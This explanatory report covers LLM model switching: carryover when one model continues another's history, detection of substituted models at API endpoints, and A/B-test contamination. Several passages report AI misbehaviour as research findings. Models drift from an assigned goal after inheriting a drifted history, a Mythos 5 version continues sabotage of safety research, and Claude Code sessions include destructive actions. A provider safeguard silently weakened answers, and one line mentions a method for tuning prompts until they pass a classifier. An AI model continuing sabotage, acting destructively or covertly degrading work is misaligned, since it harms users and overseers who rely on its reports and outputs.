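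Outside testers have mostly tested the model alone. The AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 without external classifiers and said so when reporting its results, so readers know that the 11.1% rate of partial refusals on safety research came from the model alone.

The model alone and the system users reach still need separate tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions again share one underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. More organisations can now apply for access to Mythos, so the results for the model alone apply directly to a growing number of users.

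## Experiments in which one model continues another's conversation

To measure carryover between models, researchers have model A write the early turns of a conversation and model B write the rest. They then compare B's result with its result on the same task when it wrote the early turns too.

For an ordered pair of models, the *switch effect* is

Δ(A→B) = E[ s(A→B) − s(B→B) ]

Here, s is the score on a task, s(B→B) is B's score when it continues its own history, and E is the average over tasks. A negative effect means B does worse with A's history than with its own.

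A user who starts with A and is moved to B has a different comparison in mind, between the answer they got and the one A would have given:

s(A→B) − s(A→A) = [ s(A→B) − s(B→B) ] + [ s(B→B) − s(A→A) ]

On average, the difference between the answer after a switch and the answer the original model would have given is the switch effect plus the gap between the two models working alone. A weak fallback can therefore benefit from a strong model's history and still give the user a worse answer than the strong model would have.

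### Nine models and one switched turn

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* applied this design to every ordered pair of nine models, using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. B wrote only the final turn. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score is the word overlap between its last answer and a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all of them by the end.

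Switching models for one turn changed the scores. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 16 had a statistically significant effect at the 95% level on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, while about four would be expected by chance on each benchmark. The effects ranged from −4.5 to +4.2 points on CoQA and from −7.6 to +13.1 points on Multi-IF. For comparison, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini score 10 points apart on Multi-IF when each works alone.

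The effect of a switch from A to B says little about the effect of a switch from B to A:

| Model A | Model B | Benchmark | B continues A's history | A continues B's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | Multi-IF | +13.1 | −3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | Multi-IF | +9.6 | −7.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-IF | −6.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 nano | CoQA | +4.2 | −2.1 |
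| GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek V3.2 | CoQA | −4.5 | +0.6 |

The −3.5, −0.5 and +0.6 could easily be chance.

The largest gain came when a model continued a stronger model's conversation. GPT-5 nano succeeded in 33.3% of Multi-IF conversations on its own and in 46.5% after Sonnet 4.5 had answered two turns. Sonnet also scored 46.5% on its own. GPT-5 nano may have copied the format Sonnet had established. Part of the gain also reflects how well Sonnet had followed the earlier instructions.

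The first model's strength does not fully explain the effect. On its own, Qwen 2.5 72B scores only one point higher than GPT-5 nano, yet its history raised nano's score by 12.1 points. In a related test, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) examined whether 15 open-weight models could recover from misleading reasoning inserted into their own, or build on helpful reasoning. It concluded that optimising models for benchmarks does not account for this ability.

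Another possible explanation is that a baseline was too low by chance. GPT-5 nano's score with its own history is the baseline for eight comparisons, so if it was a few points too low, all eight effects would look too favourable. The score's 95% confidence interval runs from 27.3% to 39.9%. On Multi-IF, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with every other model's history than with their own, and they account for 13 of the 18 significant effects. Because these 13 results share only two baselines, they are much weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be. A second sample of conversations would show how much of the pattern is real.

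The paper also splits each switch effect into the average influence of A's histories and the average sensitivity of B to other models' histories. Together, these terms predict 70% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. A model's influence correlates moderately across the two benchmarks (about 0.6), but its sensitivity correlates only weakly (about 0.2). A model that copes well with other models' histories on one kind of task may therefore not do so on another.

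On CoQA, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse after nine answers by GPT-5 nano, even though the passage containing the evidence it needed stayed in the conversation throughout. This carryover probably occurred because DeepSeek V3.2 stayed consistent with those answers instead of checking the passage again.

### Switches in the middle of coding tasks

When B takes over only at the final turn, it has little time to fix or compound earlier mistakes. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. They paired a cheap model with a more capable one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol) and tested switches in both directions. They carried out 58,000 runs in total.

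The researchers fixed seven switch points in advance, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the first model's usual run length on tasks of similar difficulty. If the first model finishes before the switch point, no switch happens, so they compared only tasks that were still running. The remaining tasks differ somewhat depending on which model goes first, so the same model can have two baselines. For example, Haiku alone solved 60.7% of the tasks that remained in its own runs and 54.6% of those that remained in Opus's.

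In every handoff, the second model received the files the first had edited, and the researchers varied what else it received. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points.

| | Haiku → Opus | Luna → Sol | Opus → Haiku | Sol → Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| After a switch, with the full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
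| After a switch, with a summary by the first model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| After a switch, with the edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

With the full history, the switch effect is −10 points for Opus and −16 for Sol, which take over from weaker models, and +11 for Haiku and +17 for Luna, which take over from stronger ones. Some of this is expected, because the first model has already done part of the work, well or badly.

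Opus alone cost $0.72 per task, while letting it continue Haiku's run cost $1.61 in total. Abandoning Haiku's run and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and solved 10 percentage points more of the tasks. Haiku's runs are long, about 80 steps against 31 for Opus, and each call to Opus after the switch has to process that history. In the GPT pair, having Sol continue the other model's run cost less than using Sol alone, $0.36 against $0.47, but solved far fewer tasks.

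Strong models improved a run less when they took over later. Opus recovered 57% of the gap between Haiku's score and its own after early switches, and 39% after late ones. For Sol, the figures were 44% and 30%. Haiku benefited more from Opus when the switch came later, while timing made little difference to Luna.

The best remedy depends on the direction of the switch. Withholding the weak model's history and passing on only its edited files raised Sol's score by 12 points (95% interval 9 to 15). Withholding the strong model's history lowered the scores of both weak models by about 5 points. A summary barely changed the scores, but it cut the cost of switching from Haiku to Opus to $0.75. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its score by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Opus still scored about 7 points below its own baseline when it received only the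 files, so Haiku's unfinished edits probably caused some of the drop.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found much the same asymmetry with other models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Kimi K3 solved 73.5% of the tasks alone, 47.8% when it took over from the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B 30% of the way through a run, and 37.2% when it took over at 75%. When Qwen took over from Kimi 45% of the way through, it solved 72.6% for 61.5% less money. Sol was an exception, scoring slightly higher when it took over early from Qwen than when it worked alone, but with 113 tasks the difference could be chance.

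Safety fallbacks have usually gone from a stronger model to a weaker one. The coding results are therefore evidence against the handoff having hurt Opus 4.8's performance in Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials. A wider ability gap between the two models on the flagged tasks is the more likely explanation for the missing points.

### Conversations with fixed user messages

A coding agent gets its whole task at the start, whereas chatbot users often add requirements as they go. Ganz and colleagues imitated these users by dividing each of 535 tasks into 3 to 12 pieces. The model received one piece per turn, word for word and in a fixed order, regardless of its earlier answers, and only its final answer counted. The user's messages were identical in every run, so differences between runs could come only from the models. The drawback is that a real user would object to a bad answer or clarify the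 request.

The researchers switched models after the first turn, halfway through or just before the last turn. Averaging their results over these positions and five kinds of task gives much smaller effects than in the coding runs:

| Switch | Second model alone | After the switch | Switch effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku → Opus | 76.9 | 74.2 | −2.7 |
| Opus → Haiku | 62.1 | 67.1 | +5.0 |
| Luna → Sol | 76.0 | 76.8 | +0.8 |
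| Sol → Luna | 69.9 | 70.1 | +0.3 |

The likely reason is that no model can solve the task until the last piece arrives, and by then the second model has everything it needs to write a fresh answer. On maths problems, Opus scored 94.2% both alone and at all three switch points.

History mattered more when the answer was a program that grew from turn to turn. Haiku solved 65% of the programming tasks alone and 85% when it wrote only the last turn after Opus. Opus solved 92% alone and 80% when it wrote only the last turn after Haiku. Each figure comes from one run of 100 tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the quality of an earlier draft can evidently affect a model's result even when the model has seen every requirement.

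On questions that required web searches, Sol recovered 96% of the gap when it took over from Luna. The penalty for taking over therefore depends heavily on whether the weaker model's work gets in the way. Search results seem easy to build on, unlike half-finished code.

### Inherited misbehaviour

Carryover can also affect safety findings. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock-trading task, while messages during the task pushed them towards cutting emissions instead. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Because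 all the takeovers in this test used the same GPT-4o-mini run, the result shows that a bad history can make a model that behaves well alone drift from its goal, but not how often this happens.

In Anthropic's June system card, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar contrast in a pre-release version of Mythos 5. The model never sabotaged AI safety research on its own initiative. When the Institute gave it a history in which the sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for three other Claude models. The Institute notes that models may never encounter such histories in real use. However, a product that switches models could give a model a history of misconduct it did not start.

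Anthropic also uses unfinished histories to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that action, and had several models continue for up to eight actions. In earlier experiments of this kind, Anthropic found that models were more likely to act destructively when continuing histories they had written themselves.

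Anthropic attributes the result to selection, not to a model's own history making it more reckless. Suppose that two models are unaffected by who wrote the history and are equally destructive overall, but in different situations. Model A acts destructively half the time in ten situations where B never does, and B acts destructively half the time in ten others where A never does. All of A's destructive sessions come from its own ten situations, so rerunning them gives a rate of 50% for A and 0% for B. Rerunning B's destructive sessions gives the opposite result.

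To correct this, Anthropic collected sessions from several Mythos and Opus versions, ran the analysis on each version's sessions and averaged the results. In the example, this gives 25% for both models, which correctly shows that they are equal. But 25% is far above the rate in ordinary use, because every session was chosen for ending badly. The averaging also works only if each model in the comparison has contributed sessions, since a new model without any would look safer than it is.

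The measured difference between two models can depend heavily on where the conversation histories come from. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both models' sessions, but the size of the difference was “very sensitive” to which model's sessions it used. The switch-effect experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers did not choose conversations by how either model had behaved in them.

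### What deleting the fallback's turns leaves behind

An evaluator cannot isolate the requested model's behaviour by deleting the fallback's turns from the log of a mixed session. The experiments show that the average rating, q(a, X, H) in the notation used earlier, depends on the history H as well as on the answering model a. Deleting a turn removes its score from the average, but the requested model still wrote its later answers with that turn in its context.

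Suppose a share c of the requested model's turns come after a fallback, and the inherited histories change its average rating on those turns by δ. Its average rating across the remaining log is then off by c × δ. If c is 25% and δ is −10 points, which is about the effect of Haiku's history on Opus, the requested model would look 2.5 points worse than it would have with its own histories. Deleting every turn after the first fallback would remove the inherited histories, but it would leave mostly early turns and sessions that never triggered a classifier, which reintroduces the selection problem.

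Carryover can reverse the ranking of two models. In the coding runs, Sol solved 67.5% of tasks after taking over from Luna, and Luna solved 81.0% after taking over from Sol. Crediting each run to the model that finished it would put Luna 13.5 points ahead, although Sol leads by 22 to 25 points when each works alone. To interpret an answer's score, an evaluator therefore needs to know which models wrote the preceding history as well as which model wrote the answer.

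### From single switches to long sessions

Agents that work for days may complete many tasks and switch models several times. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied series of linked tasks, such as buying compatible products within one budget, and switched models after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the series. Histories from stronger models again generally helped the model that took over, and those from weaker models generally hurt it. The effect of switching had a correlation of 0.93 with the ability gap between the two models.

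The correlation was still 0.91 in runs where both histories had the same pattern of successes and failures, so earlier mistakes cannot be the only cause. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because both quantities subtract the score the second model gets when working alone, and any error in that score moves them together. This is unlikely to explain most of the relationship, since the ability gaps reach nearly 50 points.

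The models also copied each other's behaviour. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, wrote more detailed shopping queries after inheriting the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. After inheriting the small model's history, the larger model checked its work less often and mentioned the budget less often, almost down to the small model's level. Summarising the history reduced this copying. After a switch, it also improved the stronger model's results but worsened the weaker model's.

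Choi and colleagues then alternated the two Qwen models over four blocks of shopping tasks and scored everything after the first block. When the small model went first, the large one handled two of the three scored blocks, but the pair completed 23.5% of the tasks. When the large model went first, it handled one of the scored blocks, and the pair completed 45.6%. Early purchases limit what an agent can buy later, so a good start matters more here than in most conversations. Still, ranking the two systems by the large model's share of scored turns would have put the worse one first. On travel planning, the difference was much smaller, 29.3% against 33.1%.

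Products also differ in how much of a long conversation they pass to the next model. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had six models continue the same recorded GPT-5 sessions. Given only the most recent part of the transcript, Claude Sonnet 5 met every requirement in 41.1% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite in 30.7%. Given the full history, Gemini was slightly ahead, with 53.9% to Claude's 52.1%. An experiment that passes on the whole conversation may therefore rank fallback models differently from a product that shortens it.

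When an agent builds on earlier work, the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, since it appears across several model families and benchmarks. We can't assume that the size of the effect in one product will hold in another. In conversation, the evidence is mixed even on the direction, with effects near zero for one pair of models and above 10 points for others.

None of these experiments reproduces the timing of a safety fallback. The researchers fixed the switch points in advance, whereas a classifier switches models because of what the conversation contains. The conversation before a real fallback is therefore unusual, and the user may respond to the switch by rephrasing the request or giving up. The two models may also be closer in ability than those in the experiments, as Fable 5 and Opus 5 are. If the pattern Choi and colleagues found holds for Fable 5 and Opus 5, differences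 in ability should cause little carryover between them, though differences in format or habits could still cause some.

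## Detecting from outside which model answered

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a question about virology or malware could trigger a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. A request for help building a frontier language model could instead get a deliberately weakened answer from Fable 5 itself, without any notice. The name on that answer was correct, so an evaluator who checked every label and usage record would have found nothing unusual.

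### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The safeguard targeted requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, preserves the original description, which Anthropic has since removed from its system card. Anthropic could rewrite the prompt, fine-tune a small set of weights, or use steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

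Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it most wanted to stop were also the most likely to ignore them.

Anthropic did not explain why it had kept the safeguard hidden until it ended the secrecy. Its statement, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter's review of the system card, said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to the statement, a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and Anthropic could release it sooner. The technical argument is plausible, because a hidden safeguard doesn't show users whether it has flagged a prompt, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published a method that uses that signal to repeatedly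 adjust a prompt until it gets past a classifier. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the same argument would apply to hacking requests, for which Anthropic chose a visible fallback.

Objections began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, as saying that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier that openly downgraded such requests.

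Other objections were about what users could find out. Users cannot report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that had helped it correct earlier classifiers. Safety researchers could not tell whether their work was close enough to frontier development to trigger the safeguard. Anthropic's launch post listed the visible safeguards but left this one out. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that suspicion would have spread much further than 0.03% of traffic, because any odd answer about machine learning could look like sabotage.

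Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

One commenter on the essay was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and wrote that the work was so good they would not have known without the notice. If an attentive user cannot recognise a switch to a different model, a slightly weakened version of the same model must be even harder to notice.

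### A statistical test of model identity

Researchers have developed more sensitive tests than a user's impression, mostly to catch companies that charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the problem as a hypothesis test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each prompt x has a whole distribution of possible answers y. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint, the online service under test, has the same distribution as a trusted reference copy of the model:

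P_endpoint(y | x) = P_reference(y | x) for every prompt x

A test can raise a false alarm by flagging an endpoint that serves the right model, or it can pass an endpoint that serves a different one. Its statistical power is the probability that it flags an endpoint serving a different model. A flag indicates that the answers differ from the reference, but it does not identify the model that produced them.

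Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint:

1. Take 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations and send each to the endpoint once.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference copy, using the same settings.
3. Score every answer by how unusual its wording is for the reference model. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used.
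4. For each prompt, find the share of reference answers with a lower score than the endpoint's answer, and break ties at random. This gives a number r between 0 and 1.
5. Check whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers, so about 10 of the 100 values should fall in each tenth of the range. Another model tends to use words that the reference model finds less likely, which pushes the values towards 1. The test measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value:

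ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

Each term in the sum compares a value with its expected position under an even spread. The test flags the endpoint if an ω² this large would occur less than 5% of the time with the right model.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on small open models while varying the share of requests that went to an altered version, and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. The average power was 86% to 90% when the altered version had a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safety rules, 39% to 64% when it was compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 5% to 13% with the milder 8-bit compression, which is hardly better than the false-alarm rate.

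The test requires the reference model's weights to generate and score answers, so outsiders can run it on open models such as Llama and Qwen but not on Fable 5 or GPT-6.

### When only some requests go to another model

In partial substitution, the endpoint sends a share q of requests to another model and answers the rest with the right one. The distribution of its answers is then a mixture:

P_endpoint = (1 − q) · P_reference + q · P_other

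Subtracting P_reference from both sides gives a difference of q · (P_other − P_reference), so at a share of 10% the difference is a tenth of what complete substitution would produce. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so a test that relies on the overall shift needs about 1/q² times as many requests as it would for complete substitution. If 100 requests are enough to detect complete substitution, a 10% share needs about 10,000 and a 1% share about a million.

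Cai and colleagues found that a test's power to detect a substituted model fell quickly as fewer of the answers came from the substitute. They mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from compressed, 8-bit versions of the same models. Their test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares two sets of answers by how often they have the same token in the same position. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag the original. For smaller models, the test usually flagged the answers about 5% of the time even when they all came from the compressed version.

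Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise a model's style. Earlier work had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing, when comparing a model with its compressed version. Benchmark scores were little better for detection, since compressed models scored almost the same as the originals. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

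Compression is especially hard to detect because it is meant to leave the answers unchanged. A switch to a clearly different model should be easier, but only if the test can distinguish it from the many harmless differences between honest providers.

### Honest settings that look like substitution

Two companies can serve the same open model and produce noticeably different text. They may choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the wording is), penalise repetition, or add their own system prompts. The serving software can also affect the text. When Cai and colleagues set two models to always pick the most likely next token, which should give the same answer everywhere, no online service exactly matched their local copy on any of 100 prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service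 dropped the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test around this problem. Their null hypothesis is composite: an endpoint counts as honest if its answers fit the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They reason that a provider's settings shift all its answers together, whereas a second model adds individual answers that remain odd under any settings. For each answer, the test calculates

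z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √( Σₜ σₜ² )

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of the probability the reference model assigned to that token. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that the surprise would have if the reference model had chosen the token. The test first finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more of them than almost any honest configuration would produce.

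Across 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often the test caught partial substitution when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and answers were at most 30 tokens long. The test used 200 requests in every column except the last.

| Model answering some of the requests | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share | 10% share, 400 requests |
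|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 29% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release) | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |

These results are much better than the 1/q² rule suggests for so few requests, because a single answer from an unrelated model can stand out by itself. However, the genuine answers in these mixtures came from a local copy with default settings, so power could be lower against a real provider that uses unusual settings.

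The previous release was the hardest to detect. When its answers came from the developer's own platform and were up to 400 tokens long, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it gave 25% of the answers. Consumer products usually fall back to a close relative of the requested model, such as Opus 4.8 for Fable 5, so the switches that users meet most often may be among the hardest to detect from text.

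Allowing for honest variation also makes substitution harder to detect. Mei and colleagues recalibrated adapted versions of the rank test and the maximum mean discrepancy test to accept the same range of honest configurations. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected the main substitute models when they answered 10% of requests. The earlier results for the rank test still hold, but only if the auditor knows the provider's settings. In its live audit, the rank test flagged two Llama endpoints, run by Nebius and Novita, in 96% and 99% of trials. Either undisclosed settings or substitution could explain these results.

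Even the new test can flag honest endpoints. It flagged one endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. Consumer apps also have system prompts, often long ones, so a test calibrated on the bare model would probably flag an app that served exactly the model it named. Mei and colleagues also wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits when they left repetition and similar penalties out of the configurations they counted as honest.

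### Closed models

Asking a closed model for its name is the simplest check, and it gives weak evidence. Cai and colleagues put such questions to four open models, 500 times each, and the answers gave at most the model's family and developer. Questions about size or compression got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. The check was much less accurate when a system prompt told other models they were Llama, made by Meta. ChatGPT's router may also send the question to a different model from the one that handled the task. Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard active could have correctly given its name while holding back on the task.

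Outsiders can also compare two sets of answers from a closed model, for example from two cloud platforms or two dates. The maximum mean discrepancy test needs only the text of the answers and can show that the two sets differ. It cannot show which set, if either, came from the unaltered model, and it would miss a change that affected both equally.

In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a test that uses only reasoning summaries, the short accounts of a model's thinking that companies such as OpenAI and Google show in place of the full reasoning. Before deployment, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own list of tokens, then trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use the listed tokens slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts these tokens in a published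 summary and checks whether the count fits the claimed model.

This is a watermark, so it works only if the provider takes part from the start. The auditor then needs no access to the provider's systems during the audit. The test reliably detected switches between model families and sizes, though heavy rewriting of the summaries weakened it.

The result applies to the summary, not necessarily to the answer. A provider could pass the test by having the claimed model write the summary and another model write the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest additional checks to link the summary to the answer. Their test also defines identity as a model's family and size, so it could easily miss a hidden safeguard that weakened the same model's answers.

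### The limit at 0.03% of traffic

Suppose that an auditor had tried to find Fable 5's hidden safeguard by sending random requests, each with an independent 0.03% chance of triggering it. As with misrouted requests, the chance of at least one affected answer in n requests is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

If each answer independently has a 0.03% chance of being affected, an auditor needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997), or about 10,000, answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one affected answer. That sample would contain about three affected answers on average, but the auditor would not know which they were.

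Finding those three would be very hard. The test by Mei and colleagues allows 5 to 8 unusual answers per 200 before it flags an endpoint, which is roughly 100 times 0.03%. Running it would also require Fable 5's weights. Comparing success rates would be even less practical. If the safeguard lowered success on affected requests from 80% to 40%, overall success would fall by only 0.012 percentage points. By the rule of thumb used for the 2025 misrouting, detecting that drop would take about 180 million answers with the safeguard and as many without it.

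The assumption of independent requests also makes the task look easier than it was, because Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, 30% of their requests were affected. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, 3% were. No other organisation received weakened answers in either case, so an auditor could have sent ten million ordinary requests without receiving one. A survey would have needed about 3,000 randomly chosen organisations to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

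An auditor who knew what the safeguard targeted could do better by asking for help with training pipelines. The auditor could pose the same engineering problem in two versions, one about training a language model and one about training a weather model, and run automated tests on the resulting code. If the safeguard affected 30% of the answers to the language-model version and again cut their success rate from 80% to 40%, the overall success rates for the two versions would differ by 12 points, and about 180 answers to each version would be enough to detect the difference.

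But a gap would not prove that a safeguard caused it, since Fable 5 might be better at weather models. Finding no gap would be ambiguous too, because a few test questions from a new account may not resemble a frontier developer's work closely enough to trigger the safeguard. The design also requires testers to know what to look for. Outsiders learned of this safeguard from Anthropic's system card, and no outside test had detected it.

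### What only the provider's records can show

A text-based test evaluates a batch of answers, so even if it flags an endpoint that sends 10% of requests to another model, a user still cannot tell whether that model wrote a particular medical or legal answer. The provider's records can settle this if they identify the configuration as well as the model. During the first days of Fable 5, a log with only the model's name would have had the same entry for a normal answer and a weakened one.

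The overall rate and its distribution across users also have to come from the provider. The 0.03% figure was Anthropic's own estimate, and many people on social media insisted the real rate must be much higher. Outside tests could not have settled the dispute. To check the estimate, an independent auditor would need to see how often the safeguard fired, for which accounts, and how often by mistake.

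Specialised hardware could reduce the need to trust a provider's claim about which model ran. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider which software and weights produced an answer. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware protection reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3%. The provider has to adopt the hardware, and outsiders need a trusted fingerprint of the genuine weights to compare with the proof.

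Such a proof would identify the model that gave an answer, but not why the router chose it. To correct for selection, an evaluator also needs each model's propensity, the probability that the router would choose it for that request. Repeating a request many times could give a rough estimate if the product shows which model gave each answer, but the conversation history and the account also affect the choice, and the router may have changed since the original request. For a past conversation, only a record made when the router chose the model can supply the propensities.

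## Contamination between conditions in A/B tests

The company that runs a product can set the propensities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of the product and compares the two groups' average outcomes. Random assignment removes selection, because the difficulty of a request no longer affects which version answers it, but it does not remove carryover.

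An A/B test relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. A unit is whatever the experimenter assigns at random, such as a user, a session or a turn. SUTVA requires that each treatment has only one version and that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. If z₁, …, zₙ are the treatments of n units, the second requirement is

Yᵢ(z₁, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

A product that switches models can violate both requirements. If one group gets Fable 5.2 but some of its requests fall back to Opus, the label "Fable 5.2" covers more than one treatment. The experimenter can solve this by defining the treatment as the whole served system, including the fallback. The second requirement is harder to meet, and whether it is met depends on the choice of unit.

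### Randomising the model at every turn

Suppose that a company flips a coin at every turn to choose between a strong and a weak model, and that success also depends on which model wrote the previous answer:

| Answering model | After a strong-model answer | After a weak-model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 70% |
| Weak | 60% | 50% |

The strong model would succeed on 80% of turns if it answered all of them, and the weak model on 50%, a difference of 30 points. In the experiment, half of each model's turns follow an answer by the other model, which affects whether they succeed. The measured success rates are therefore 75% and 55%, a difference of only 20 points.

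The 20 points are the immediate effect of changing the model for one turn. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) treats carryover as interference over time and defines the cumulative effect as the immediate effect plus carryover, which here is 20 + 10 = 30 points. These numbers are invented, but the coding experiments found carryover in the same direction.

Meta's pre-release comparisons of chatbot versions have a similar limitation. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), annotators see a reply from each version at every turn, and a randomly chosen reply continues the conversation, regardless of which one they preferred. The history then favours neither version, but it mixes replies from both, so neither would have produced it alone.

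*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot product from the company Chai that drew one of three small models at random for each reply. The study gave the blend and each single model to separate groups of users, rather than comparing the turns that each model wrote, and found that the blend's users were more engaged than those of any single model. If the effect of a reply did not depend on earlier replies, we would expect the blend to score close to the average of the three models. The result suggests that the effect does depend on them, although engagement here means time spent, which is not the same as quality.

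### Sessions, users and time blocks

Larger units prevent some kinds of contamination and leave others:

| Unit | Remaining contamination | Effect that the test estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Between turns of a session | Changing the model for one turn |
| Session | Between sessions of the same user | Using one version for a session |
| User | Between users who share servers or a router | Giving a user one version throughout the test |
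| Time block | Between one block and the next | Changing the version for everyone |

Most of the recent published tests randomise users. Meta typically gives each version to 10% of traffic and measures engagement over a week. *PageLLM* (2025), a test of a shopping search engine with over 10 million users, assigned users by ID to prevent cross-contamination. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, randomised 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between no sales agent, the agent his company sells and one based on a frontier model, and kept returning visitors in the same group.

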